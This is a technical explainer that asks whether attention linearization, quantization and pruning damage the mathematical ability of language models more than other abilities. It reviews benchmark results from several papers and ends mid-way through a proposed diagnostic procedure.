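Replacing a model's attention leaves all of its MLPs in place, including those that perform addition, but changes how information reaches them. Developers replace full attention because it needs a lot of memory on long texts. Each layer stores keys (numbers used to match a token with later ones) and values (the information later tokens can copy) for every token the model has read. In Qwen3 4B, this comes to 73,728 numbers per token across all layers. After 32,768 tokens, the model stores 2.4 billion numbers, about 60% as many as it has weights.

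Linear attention keeps a table of fixed size, called the state, and updates it at each token. If a head's keys and values have 128 numbers each, its state has 16,384 entries, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens combined. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in two reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and MiMo 7B. At 128,000 tokens, the converted models needed about a quarter as much memory for past text as the originals, and under heavy load they produced roughly twice as many tokens per second.

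### What a fixed-size state loses

The simplest kind of linear attention works like this:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

output = S_t q_t

Here k_t and v_t are the new token's key and value, S_t is the state, and q_t is the query, which specifies what to retrieve for the current token. Suppose two tokens store the values 7 and 5 under the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and a later token's query is (1, 0), which matches the first key. The state returns 7 × 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 10 instead of 7, because the keys overlap. Full attention applies an exponential function to the query's overlap with each key, which exaggerates the differences between the overlaps. If it first multiplies the overlaps by 10, it puts 98% of its weight on the 7 and returns 6.96.

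Gated DeltaNet, a newer kind of linear attention, reduces the interference. Before it writes a value, it subtracts what the state already returns for that key:

S_t = α S_{t−1} (I − β k_t k_tᵀ) + β v_t k_tᵀ

α sets how much of the old state survives and β sets how strongly the layer writes. With both at 1, the state in the example returns exactly 5 for the second key and 7.48 for the first. A real value is a long list of numbers, and a model can learn keys that overlap less. But no more than 128 keys of 128 numbers can avoid overlapping altogether, so a long text always causes some blurring. Most recent conversions therefore produce hybrids, which keep full attention in some of the layers.

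### The usual recipe

Developers start by copying the original attention weights into the new layers and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The copied weights don't determine how fast the new layers' state should fade or how strongly each token should be written to it, because full attention has no such settings. *Taylor-Calibrate* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates these settings from the original attention patterns. If a head attends 35 tokens back on average, its state is set to fade by about 2% per token, so that half remains after 35 tokens. With these estimates and a short alignment step, converted models needed 4.9 to 9.2 times fewer training tokens than with plain copying to reach the same recovery targets.

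Next, each new layer learns to match the output of the layer it replaces on the same text, while the rest of the model stays fixed. In the third step, the whole model trains by distillation from the original.

*Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (Chen, Thai and colleagues, 2026) used this recipe to convert three Qwen3 models into hybrids called HypeNet, and added a final round of fine-tuning on longer passages. The whole process used 2.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of the original models' training data. All the tokens came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

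Researchers usually don't consider mathematics when choosing which layers keep full attention. Chen and colleagues kept it in the layers whose replacement hurt retrieval the most and commonsense the least. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, converted every layer, then restored full attention to one layer at a time. They kept it in the layers where restoring it brought predictions on general web text closest to the original model's.

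### Why mathematics might suffer more than language

The argument that conversion harms mathematics by disturbing math-specific weights has several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The new attention gives the inherited MLPs different inputs | Shown |
| Arithmetic needs attention to deliver the right numbers | Shown for short sums in Llama 3 8B |
| Exact calculation tolerates less error than fluent text | Plausible |
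| Recovery training on general text rarely corrects calculations | Plausible |
| Conversion disturbs math-specific weights more than others, and this is why math scores fall | Untested |

The inputs change a lot at first. After the matching step, Raje and colleagues' models wrote coherent text that was inaccurate and unrelated to the prompt. The evidence linking attention to arithmetic comes from the circuit studies, one of which found that Llama 3 8B mostly fails at three-number sums without one head in layer 16. Those studies used full attention, so they don't show how well a linear layer could deliver the same numbers.

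#### How much error can a calculation tolerate?

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, provide some evidence that calculation tolerates less error. They took a teacher model's internal state at the end of a question, translated it into a smaller student model's coordinates with a linear map, and blended it into the student's residual stream:

new state = (1 − α) × student's state + α × translated state

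They did this on questions the teacher had answered correctly and the student had not, and counted how many the student now got right. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the best value of α was typically 0.5, and some students improved with much stronger interventions. On GSM8K, the weakest setting they tried, 0.25, was best in 99.4% of configurations, and nothing worked at 0.8 or above. They conclude that mathematical representations are much more fragile than verbal ones.

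The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The linear map explained only 26% of the variation in the student's states on GSM8K, compared with 34% on TruthfulQA, so the translated states were less accurate on GSM8K. The state at the end of a question may largely determine a one-sentence answer, but it can't contain all the intermediate results of a word problem. The experiment also measured how often an intervention fixed a wrong answer, not how much disturbance it would take to make a correct answer wrong. And it replaced part of the state at one layer without training, while conversion introduces smaller errors across many layers and then trains the model to reduce them.

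#### How often does general text correct a calculation?

Distillation averages the error over all tokens, so rare calculations contribute little to it, as they do to average curvature. But if one token in a thousand completes a calculation, a billion tokens still include a million calculations, which might be enough. The concern is still credible because, in pruning experiments with different calibration data, models pruned with web text lost more of their mathematical ability.

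More web text seems to help only a little. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two hybrids of Qwen3 1.7B almost four times as much web text in the matching and distillation steps, along with longer passages and larger batches. The hybrids' average scores on four hard tests (GSM8K, MMLU, a coding test and BIG-Bench Hard) rose from 19.8% to 23.7% and from 31.0% to 34.9%.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that a map fitted on TruthfulQA had larger errors on GSM8K than if it had always predicted the average state. An adjustment learned on one kind of text may therefore not carry over to another. They fitted each of these maps on only 200 questions, though, and web text is far more varied.

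### Scores after conversion

Raje and colleagues tested seven earlier conversions and their own two on the same tasks. The table shows how much of the original model's score each converted model kept. The scores for commonsense (five multiple-choice tests) and MMLU are corrected for chance. In the retrieval tests, the model reads up to 32,000 tokens of filler text with numbers hidden in it and is then asked for the numbers.

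| Converted model | Commonsense | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRWKV6 7B | 99% | 80% | 30% | 31% | 0% |
| Llamba 1B | 101% | 31% | 73% | 33% | 0% |
| Llamba 3B | 106% | 70% | 71% | 20% | 1% |
| Zebra-Llama 3B | 106% | 75% | 88% | 51% | 44% |
| Zebra-Llama 8B | 98% | 79% | 71% | 50% | 68% |
| HypeNet 2B | 96% | 41% | 1% | 6% | 39% |
| HypeNet 5B | 97% | 61% | 16% | 14% | 58% |
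| Raje: Qwen3 4B | 75% | 71% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Raje: MiMo 7B | 85% | 92% | 106% | 97% | 101% |

On commonsense and mathematics alone, the seven earlier models fit the hypothesis very well. Each kept at least 96% of its commonsense performance but at most 51% of its MATH-500 performance. HypeNet 2B is the most extreme case. It solved 1.1% of the GSM8K problems, while Qwen3 1.7B, the model it was converted from, solved 83.5%.

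But commonsense tests are a poor measure of whether a converted model has kept its language ability. Li and colleagues found that one did well on them even when its attention covered only the last 16 tokens. A model converted to linear attention nearly matched the original when it kept a single full-attention layer. The questions are short and depend mostly on knowledge stored in the weights, so damage to attention barely affects the scores.

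Conversion also lowered scores on other language tests. QRWKV6 and the two Llamba models, which have no full attention left, almost completely lost the ability to retrieve a number from filler text, a task that requires no mathematics. MMLU scores fell in every model. Llamba 1B kept a much smaller share of its MMLU performance than of its GSM8K score, although its MMLU score was only 21 points above chance before conversion.

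A model can lose long-range retrieval and still keep most of its arithmetic. Llamba 3B kept 71% of its GSM8K score but only 1% of its retrieval score, while HypeNet 5B kept 16% of its GSM8K score and 58% of its retrieval score. Grade-school problems are short, so a linear layer may be able to hold their numbers.

Raje and colleagues' own conversion of Qwen3 4B kept 95% of its MATH-500 score but only 71% of its above-chance performance on MMLU, whereas conversion usually damages mathematics more. Their recovery data included a lot of mathematics and retrieval, which suggests that the training used in a conversion affects which abilities it damages most.

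### The new architecture or the recovery data?

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training on web pages may weaken instruction-following and other behavior that the original model learned after pretraining. They say this shortcoming is common among existing methods for converting models into hybrids, and that how to recover that behavior efficiently is an open question. HypeNet's low mathematics scores could therefore come from its new attention, its recovery data, or both.

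Web text can't cause the damage on its own during distillation. An unconverted model would be trained to match an identical copy of itself, so its error would be zero and its weights wouldn't change. The new attention has to damage the model first, and the text then influences what training repairs. The last round of fine-tuning, however, could change even an unconverted model, because Tan and colleagues, who based their procedure on Chen's, trained their models in this round to predict the next token of the web text itself. A simple control would be to fine-tune the original Qwen3 on the same billion tokens and test it on GSM8K.

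#### Different architectures with the same data

The comparison of designs in HydraHead shows how much the architecture can matter. Tan and colleagues converted Qwen3 1.7B in several ways, using the same recipe and the same web text each time. They averaged the four hard tests, and also six easier ones that mostly measure commonsense:

| Design | Hard tests | Easy tests | Retrieval of one item, 64,000 tokens or more |
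|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in selected layers, as in HypeNet | 19.8% | 59.7% | 85.0% |
| The same, with Gated DeltaNet in the other layers | 16.4% | 58.2% | 7.0% |
| Full attention in selected heads (HydraHead) | 31.0% | 62.1% | 87.5% |
| Attention to the last 4,000 tokens plus Gated DeltaNet, in every layer | 47.3% | 63.4% | 3.7% |

The last design scored highest on the hard tests and lowest on long-range retrieval. Most short problems fit inside a window of 4,000 tokens, so every layer could still solve them with exact attention. Since the recovery text was the same for every design, the architecture must account for the 31-point range in the hard scores. The results don't show how much of that range comes from mathematics, because GSM8K makes up only a quarter of the average.

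The same change can also affect two models very differently. Raje and colleagues tried a cruder conversion without distillation, in which three-quarters of the layers could attend only to the first four tokens and the last 256. MiMo still solved 51.0% of the MATH-500 problems, while Qwen3 4B solved 17.4%. Both models failed almost completely at retrieval.

#### Different data with similar architectures

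HypeNet 5B and Raje's hybrid both come from Qwen3 4B and keep full attention in about a quarter of the layers. HypeNet 5B scored 11.8% on MATH-500. Raje and colleagues continued training an early version of their hybrid on fixed texts, including worked math solutions, and after 400 million tokens it scored 78.1%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the hybrids use different kinds of linear attention and keep different layers. Raje's model also wrote out long reasoning before answering, which HypeNet's training didn't cover. But the gap is so large that mathematical text in the recovery data probably explains much of it.

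### Training on the converted model's own solutions

Raje and colleagues' main addition to the recipe is a long stage of on-policy distillation. The converted model writes its own solution to a problem, then trains to match the original model's next-token probabilities at every point in that solution. In ordinary distillation the text is fixed, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. This matters especially for linear attention, because an early mistake enters the state and affects everything that follows.

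This stage initially limited solutions to 512 tokens and doubled the limit whenever the model stopped improving, up to 32,000. It used two billion of the about three billion tokens used for the whole conversion.

To isolate the effect, they gave the same hybrid the same mixture of problems but trained it on text from different writers. These are the scores after 400 million tokens:

| Who wrote the training text | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
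|---|---|---|---|
| The converted model | 87.0% | 33.3% | 31.7% |
| The original model | 80.0% | 17.5% | 16.7% |
| The datasets' own solutions | 78.1% | 17.1% | 15.8% |

Training the model on its own text helped much more than training it on the original model's solutions, and the gap was largest on competition problems, which need the longest answers. All three cases used the same architecture and mixture of problems, so neither can explain the gap.

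#### Is 66% to 93% a fair comparison?

Averaged over six math tests, the two new models kept 83% and 93% of their original models' performance. The best earlier model, Zebra-Llama 3B, kept 66.4%. But its original, Llama 3.2 3B, was much weaker, averaging only 30.5% and solving almost none of the AIME problems. On GSM8K, Zebra-Llama 3B kept 88% of its original's score, and the new Qwen3 hybrid kept 90%.

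The improvement is clearer on harder problems and in absolute scores. The Qwen3 hybrid kept 95% of its MATH-500 score, while Zebra-Llama 3B kept 51%. The new models averaged 67.6% and 72.2% across all the math tests, and no earlier converted model averaged more than 21.6%.

Recovery still wasn't complete. On AIME 2024, the Qwen3 hybrid solved 52.5% of the problems on a single attempt, compared with 73.8% for the original. Both hybrids also lost more on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, than on GSM8K itself. The Qwen3 hybrid kept 79% of its GSM-Symbolic score and the MiMo hybrid kept 92%. One possible explanation is that part of their success on GSM8K comes from familiarity with the problems.

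#### Lost or misaligned?

The recovery suggests that conversion leaves much of the mathematical ability in the weights. The hybrids kept all the original models' MLPs, and three billion tokens is very little compared with pretraining. Their MATH-500 scores also rose quickly early in on-policy training, then leveled off near the original models' scores. We would expect this if the MLPs could still calculate and the new attention mainly had to learn to give them suitable inputs.

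But relearning could produce the same curve. On-policy training corrected the models at every token across two billion tokens of text, much of it mathematics, and could change any weight, including those in the MLPs. Models that have lost half their layers can also regain a good deal of their mathematical ability when they train on mathematics, as the Minitron depth model did.

A more direct test would be to freeze all of the inherited MLPs and train only the attention. If mathematical performance recovered just as well, the original MLP weights must still have been adequate. If it recovered only after the MLPs were unfrozen, those weights were no longer good enough for the new model, though this wouldn't show whether they had lost information or just needed adjusting to a new kind of input.

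### Following the weights through a conversion

None of the results above follows math-specific weights from the original model into the converted one, so they can't confirm the final step of the argument. Researchers could do this by running MathNeuro on the original model and recording which weights it selects. They would also need a control set from the same layers, with weights of similar size that matter for other text. Otherwise, a difference between the sets might only reflect MathNeuro's tendency to choose medium-sized weights.

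They would then save the model after each step of the recipe and give every version the same fixed passages. For the math-specific weights W in a table and their inputs X, the relative disturbance is

‖W′X′ − WX‖ / ‖WX‖

where W′ and X′ are the weights and inputs after conversion. The numerator has two sources:

W′X′ − WX = W (X′ − X) + (W′ − W) X′

The first term comes from the shifted inputs and the second from the weight changes made in training. Suppose a weight of 0.5 used to receive an input of 4 and now receives 3, and training has raised the weight to 0.6. The shifted input lowers the weight's contribution by 0.5, from 2.0 to 1.5, and the larger weight restores 0.3, bringing it to 1.8. A weight can therefore change a lot because training is restoring its contribution, so measuring only how far the weights moved would be misleading.

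The hypothesis predicts that math-specific weights will show a larger disturbance on math text than the control weights do on ordinary text, and that this disturbance will shrink as math scores recover. Even then, the disturbance and the scores could change together without one causing the other, so the researchers should also intervene. They could feed the original model's MLP inputs into the converted model while it completes a short sum. If the right answer returned, the error came from the inputs and the MLPs still worked. They could also restore the original math-specific weights in the converted model and compare the effect with that of restoring the control weights. Using short sums with one-token answers would prevent the difficulty of writing a long solution from affecting the results.

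Tan and colleagues have already done something similar for retrieval. In Qwen3 1.7B, they replaced each head's output with its output on an altered prompt, and found that only 29 of the 448 heads, scattered over many layers, were critical for retrieving a number from a long text. Keeping full attention in the highest-ranked quarter of the heads gave 98.7% accuracy on single-item retrieval at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, compared with 59.4% for the same number of heads chosen at random. The average on the hard tests also rose, from 26.2% to 31.7%.

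Researchers could instead rank the heads by their effect on arithmetic and repeat the conversion. If GSM8K scores then fell much less than with the retrieval heads, the damage would depend on how attention delivers numbers. If the choice of heads made no difference, the recovery data or the MLPs would be a more likely cause.

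## When a compressed model gets a problem wrong, has it lost the mathematics?

A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time solves 95% of problems that take 50 steps. If its accuracy per step falls to 99%, it solves only 61%. A change that damages every ability equally can therefore look like selective damage to mathematics, because mathematics takes more steps.

### How errors accumulate

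If each step has a reliability of r, the chance of getting all n steps right is rⁿ. This assumes that errors are independent, that every step is necessary, and that the model never corrects a mistake. The result depends heavily on these assumptions. In each row below, the model averages 99% reliability over 50 steps:

| Assumption | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, no correction | 61% |
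| All the errors fall on a tenth of the problems | 90% |
| All the errors fall on one hard step in each problem | 50% |
| The model corrects half of its errors | 78% |

Checking can also do harm. If a model rechecks each right answer 20 times, and each check has a 2% chance of making it switch to a wrong one, it loses about a third of its right answers.

### Rounding every weight

Quantization is a good test of error accumulation because it disturbs nearly all the weights a little and doesn't select any for removal. Models usually store each weight in 16 bits. Low-bit methods take a group of weights, often 128, and round each one to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values:

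ŵ = s (q − z)

Here q is a whole number between 0 and 2ᵇ − 1 for b bits, s is the spacing, and z shifts the range so that zero is one of the allowed values. If the weights in a group run from −0.6 to 0.8, three bits allow eight values 0.2 apart, so a weight of 0.29 becomes 0.2. Four bits allow 16 values about 0.09 apart, so the same weight becomes 0.28.

Two common methods, GPTQ and AWQ, reduce the damage from rounding. After GPTQ rounds some weights, it adjusts the remaining ones to compensate, much as SparseGPT does after deleting weights. AWQ rescales the weights before rounding so that those applied to the most active inputs lose less precision.

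*Quantization Meets Reasoning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Using eight bits for both weights and activations changed GSM8K and MATH scores by less than two points. Four-bit weights lowered scores more, especially on MATH.

We can check whether the length of the solutions explains this. GSM8K solutions take two to eight steps, and Li and colleagues estimate that MATH solutions take 15 or more. Suppose the typical numbers are 5 and 15, and quantization lowers the reliability of every step by the same factor. The share of its MATH score that a model keeps should then be the cube of the share it keeps on GSM8K. These are the results for AWQ:

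| Model | GSM8K retention | MATH retention, predicted | MATH retention, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 62% | 24% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 90% | 72% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98% | 94% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 86% | 63% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 98% | 92% |

This very simple model predicts roughly the right losses, with errors in both directions. It doesn't account for each step in MATH being harder, which may be why most of the larger language models lost more than it predicts. AIME adds little evidence here, because even the best intact language model solved only 10 of the 90 problems.

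#### Mathematics and general ability

Li and colleagues conclude that quantization damages mathematics disproportionately. In the Qwen2.5 models, four-bit quantization lowered scores by an average of 30% on MATH and 13% on GSM8K, but only 4–5% on five general tests. Correcting for chance makes the contrast less clear. The table shows retention with AWQ. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as meeting a minimum length, needs no such correction.

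| Model | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge (science) | CommonSenseQA | HellaSwag | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 62% | 33% | 125% | 86% | 89% | 100% |
| 1.5B | 90% | 59% | 90% | 95% | 90% | 93% |
| 3B | 98% | 88% | 85% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| 7B | 99% | 96% | 101% | 97% | 99% | 99% |

The smallest model clearly lost more in mathematics than in anything else, and its improvement on ARC-Challenge is probably noise. The 1.5B model lost more on MATH than on the other tests, but its loss on GSM8K was no larger than on ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag. The 3B model lost more on science questions than on either math test. This pattern fits a general loss of precision that does the most harm to long, difficult problems in small models.

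### Which step fails first

Li and colleagues also examined where the solutions went wrong. They first trained the models briefly to write numbered steps, so that differences in format wouldn't interfere. Five language models then looked for the first faulty step in each failed solution and classified the error. Two people settled the cases where too few of the five agreed. The automatic labels matched the final human judgment in 97.2% of 9,908 cases.

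The table combines their counts for all seven models, with AWQ and GPTQ together in the last column:

| First error | Meaning | Full precision | Four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Misunderstands the problem or overlooks a condition | 61% | 62% |
| Method | Uses the wrong procedure or formula | 12% | 16% |
| Execution | Makes a slip in arithmetic or algebra | 12% | 20% |
| Reasoning | Draws a conclusion that doesn't follow | 12% | 1% |

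Conceptual errors remain by far the most common, but the share of execution errors rises from an eighth to a fifth. Li and colleagues conclude that quantization mainly harms procedures and calculation.

The paper acknowledges that the near-disappearance of reasoning errors is misleading. Each solution gets only one label, for its first error, and reasoning errors tend to come late. If a quantized model makes an arithmetic slip in step 3 and a bad inference in step 9, only the slip counts. This masking also inflates the shares of other error types. If we leave out reasoning errors, the share of execution errors still rises from 14% to 20%, so masking doesn't explain the whole change.

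A bigger flaw is that the two columns cover different problems. The full-precision column includes every problem the intact model failed, while the four-bit column includes only those that the intact model solved and the quantized model didn't. The second set is easier, and we'd expect slips to make up a larger share of the errors on problems that a model basically understands. It would be better to run the intact model again on the problems it had solved and classify its new failures.

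The categories also overlap. One problem asks for the whole number x for which x/7 lies between 1/4 and 1/3. The quantized Llama 3.1 8B gets an upper limit of 7 instead of 7/3, and answers "2,3,4,5,6" instead of 2. One judge called this an execution error, two called it a method error, and two called it conceptual. Judges had to choose the earliest applicable category on a list, and execution came last, so the true share of execution errors may be higher.

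#### Repair with a few hundred examples

Li and colleagues then trained the quantized models to prefer a correct continuation over their own, beginning at the first faulty step. With as few as 332 examples and a few minutes of training, Qwen2.5 3B improved from 29.0% to 38.4% on MATH-500, close to the full-precision version's 39.0%. The 0.5B model improved only from 8.2% to 9.4%, compared with 16.6% at full precision.

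Such a small amount of training is unlikely to have taught the 3B model much mathematics, so most of what it regained was probably still in its weights. But after the training on numbered steps, even the full-precision Qwen2.5 7B scored only 41.6% on MATH-500, an oddly low baseline given that it had scored 72.5% on the full MATH test. Some of the repair may therefore have undone harm from the format training rather than from quantization.

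### Right answers that a model abandons

Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* and reached a different conclusion. Three-bit AWQ lowered the MATH-500 score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from 85.6% to 47.0%, while the average solution grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens.

In one problem, the model has to find the largest eight-digit number in base 2. The quantized model correctly adds 128 + 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 to get 255. It then considers whether "eight-digit" might mean something else, raises one doubt after another, and never gives a final answer.

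Lotfi and colleagues call this overthinking, and used GPT-5 to count how often it happened. The intact model got 72 of the 500 problems wrong, but had already reached the right answer in 19 of those. The quantized model got 265 wrong, 139 of them through overthinking. Counting the abandoned answers as correct would raise the intact model's score to 89.4% and the quantized model's to 74.8%, shrinking the gap from 39 points to 15.

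That is probably too generous to the quantized model, because GPT-5 was instructed to choose overthinking whenever the right answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning. A model has many chances to mention the right number in a 23,400-token solution, and if it proposes five answers but can't tell which is correct, it hasn't fully solved the problem.

The researchers also reduced overthinking without retraining the model. At each token, they subtracted a fixed amount from the scores of 50 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". The quantized model's MATH-500 score rose to 61.2%, and its overthinking errors fell from 139 to 58. Its other errors rose from 126 to 136. The intact model, without the penalty, made 53 such errors. The quantized model could therefore recover many of the answers it had abandoned, but many of its failures had another cause.

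The quantization method also made a big difference. The same model scored 71.6% with three-bit GPTQ. Lotfi and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on mathematical reasoning and AWQ on general text, so the gap may partly reflect the calibration data, as it does in pruning.

#### The tokens that change least

Lotfi and colleagues then compared the full-precision and three-bit models' predictions on the same text. They measured the difference at each token with the KL divergence:

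D = Σ p(v) log (p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the full-precision and quantized models give to token v. The result is zero if the models agree. On average, it was highest for words such as "Wait" and "But", and lowest for digits, brackets and mathematical symbols. The researchers conclude that quantization mostly affects words that express hesitation and barely changes the tokens used to do the mathematics.

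This doesn't clear arithmetic, because the divergence depends strongly on how predictable a token is. Across all positions, its rank correlation with the uncertainty of the full-precision model was 0.92. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, and that quantization shifts the difference between their scores by 1 in favor of the second. Here is the effect on an uncertain prediction and a confident one:

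| | Probability of first token, before | After | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 50% | 27% | 0.12 |
| Confident | 99.75% | 99.33% | 0.0018 |

The same disturbance produces a divergence nearly 70 times smaller on the confident prediction. The model is probably confident about most digits in a solution, since it often copies them from an earlier line. The 50 tokens that changed least also include "Answer", the "'t" of words like "don't", and the marker that ends the thinking. None of these involves calculation, but all are easy to predict in context.

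Averaging can also hide the damage quantization does. A 6 that the model copies from the question and a 6 that completes 47 × 38 = 1,786 count as the same token. If only one 6 in fifty completes a hard calculation, quantization could badly disturb those cases while hardly changing the average.

The result does show that predictable digits are fairly safe. The models sampled their solutions only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, so a wrong digit with a probability of 0.67% would never appear. Any new arithmetic errors must come from calculations where the model was already somewhat uncertain, or where quantization caused a large change that doesn't show up in the average.

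Lotfi and colleagues also applied their penalty to the 50 least-changed tokens. Accuracy fell by up to 9.5% and the solutions became longer. They take this as confirmation that these tokens don't cause the damage. But the tokens include digits and the end-of-thinking marker, and making those less likely would harm any model. A more informative test would compare digits that complete a calculation with ordinary words that are equally hard to predict.

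### Pruned models that never finish

Deleting weights also makes reasoning models run on. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, pruned several of them with SparseGPT, using calibration data from OBC-Prune, and stopped each answer at 16,384 tokens. The table shows what happened to the 7B DeepSeek-Qwen model on difficult MATH-500 problems that the intact version had solved:

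| Weights removed | Right | Finished but wrong | Never finished | Accuracy among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 4% | 4% | 95.3% |
| 60% | 78% | 5% | 17% | 93.5% |
| 70% | 26% | 7% | 67% | 78.6% |

As the share of weights removed rises from 50% to 60%, nearly all of the additional failures are unfinished answers. The pattern is weaker on programming problems. With 60% of its weights removed, the same model wrote a wrong program in 27% of cases and never finished in 48%. Of the programs it did finish, only 48% were correct.

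#### The selection effect

Accuracy among finished answers can be very misleading. On the 2025 AIME, each version of the 14B model made 120 attempts:

| Model | Finished | Right | Accuracy overall | Accuracy among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 105 | 65 | 54.2% | 61.9% |
| 60% removed | 47 | 32 | 26.7% | 68.1% |

The model scored higher in the last column after 60% of its weights were deleted, probably because it finished mostly the easier problems, as in the OBC-Prune tests. The same effect could partly explain the high accuracy in the MATH-500 table, even though the intact model had solved all of those problems.

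#### How much mathematics do the unfinished answers contain?

Raising the token limit rarely helped. When Nguyen and colleagues let the pruned 14B model continue its 73 unfinished AIME answers up to 65,536 tokens, it finished only four of them and got one right.

They then searched the unfinished MATH-500 answers for the right result, counting it only if it appeared as a conclusion, after words such as "so we get". This standard was stricter than the one Lotfi and colleagues used. With 60% of the weights removed, 41% of the 7B model's unfinished answers and 39% of the 14B model's contained the right result, typically about an eighth of the way through.

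This gives a rough limit on how much of the loss failure to stop can explain. The 14B model's score on all the difficult MATH-500 problems fell from 88.4% to 67.6%, with about 20% of its answers unfinished. If we count 39% of those as correct, the score rises to about 75%, which is still 13 points below the intact model's. Failure to stop therefore explains a little over a third of the loss in this case, compared with up to 62% of the additional errors in Lotfi's quantized 1.5B model.

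In practice, the researchers recovered less than this. Cutting off the thinking after 8,192 tokens and asking for an answer raised the 14B model's score only to 70.8%. They reached 72.5% by adding to the residual stream a direction that separates continuations that finish from those that don't.

#### Recognizing the end of a solution

The pruned models could still recognize a finished solution. Nguyen and colleagues gave them the intact model's correct MATH-500 solutions and measured the probability they assigned to the end-of-thinking marker at the point where the intact model had stopped. The 7B model assigned it a probability of 99.6% with half the weights removed and 92.4% with 60% removed, but only 4.0% with 70% removed.

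At 60%, the model seems to fail because it gets stuck repeating itself before it reaches such a point. The researchers counted a paragraph as repetitive if it shared at least half of its eight-word phrases with an earlier one. When the models continued AIME solutions that already contained the answer, a new paragraph was followed by a repetitive one 2.6% of the time in the intact 7B model and 6.4% of the time in the pruned one. After a repetitive paragraph, the chance of another was 2.9% in the intact model and 32.7% in the pruned one.

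Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that heavy pruning also destroys some ability. At 60% pruning, training the 7B model's surviving weights on correct solutions from the intact 14B model helped much more than steering did. It raised the programming score from 14.7% to 33.4%. But this training may also have taught the 7B model things it never knew, so the gain doesn't measure how much ability pruning removed.

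### Larger models usually lose less

With four-bit AWQ, Qwen2.5 0.5B lost two-thirds of its MATH score and the 7B version lost 4%. In the newer Qwen3 family, Li and colleagues found losses of 3% at 8B and 2% at 14B and 32B. Lotfi and colleagues' reasoning models show a similar trend with three-bit AWQ, but with exceptions. The table shows retention, with the science test GPQA corrected for chance:

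| Model | MATH-500 | AIME | GPQA | LiveCodeBench (code) | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 55% | 18% | 14% | 26% | +149% |
| Qwen 7B | 98% | 66% | 92% | 71% | +23% |
| Llama 8B | 90% | 27% | 45% | 66% | +5% |
| Qwen 14B | 98% | 85% | 97% | 85% | +14% |
| QwQ 32B | 99% | 78% | 95% | 83% | +6% |

(The GPQA figure for the 1.5B model means little, because even the intact version was only six points above chance.)

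Llama 8B lost far more than Qwen 7B, so size isn't the only thing that matters. Llama 8B kept just over a quarter of its AIME score, but its solutions became only slightly longer, so endless rethinking is unlikely to explain most of its losses. The four larger models all kept a smaller share of their programming scores than of their MATH-500 scores, which is more evidence that the damage depends on difficulty as well as subject.

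#### Mathematics with three-valued weights

The most extreme case comes from the company OneBit AI. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Scaling Post-Training Ternarization to Qwen3-8B*, reduced most of the model's weights to three values (−1, 0 and +1) multiplied by a shared scale, with an offset added. A small share of important weights got a second set of three values. This comes to about 1.64 bits per converted weight. The researchers expected mathematics to fall to chance, but it didn't:

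| MMLU subject | Before | After | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| College physics | 56.9% | 48.0% | 72% |
| High-school statistics | 73.1% | 56.5% | 65% |
| Elementary mathematics | 70.1% | 54.2% | 65% |
| High-school mathematics | 51.1% | 41.1% | 62% |
| Abstract algebra | 57.0% | 40.0% | 47% |
| College mathematics | 59.0% | 38.0% | 38% |

The model kept 71% of its above-chance score on MMLU as a whole, and an average of 58% in these six subjects. Its mathematics declined somewhat more than its general knowledge, but about as much as its performance on the science questions in ARC-Challenge, where it kept 60%. All of these tests are multiple-choice, which can leave a lot of damage undetected.

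The comparison with the smaller Qwen3 4B is less certain. Malik and colleagues report that several of its math scores were near chance after an earlier conversion, but the settings were different. When they repeated the tests with matching settings, they didn't report mathematics separately. Over eight general tests, the 8B model kept 78.5% of its above-chance performance and the 4B model kept 69.6%. The larger model did much better on MMLU and ARC, while the smaller one kept more on three commonsense tests, including PIQA. These results come from one conversion of each model.

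Malik and colleagues suggest that larger models are more robust because they spread the same information over more weights. Larger models may also assign a higher probability to each token they choose, in which case the same disturbance would change fewer of those choices. This advantage would then grow as errors accumulate.

### How to tell the causes apart

Researchers could start by running the intact and compressed models several times on the same problems and sorting every answer into right, wrong or unfinished. Repeated runs of the intact model would show how many problems it fails by chance. They could then test the possible causes in this order:

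1. To detect bad formatting, score the same answers with a strict rule, a flexible rule and a judge that reads the whole text. If the gap between the models nearly disappears under the judge, the mathematics is mostly intact. Qwen3 4B's changing GSM8K scores show why this should come first.
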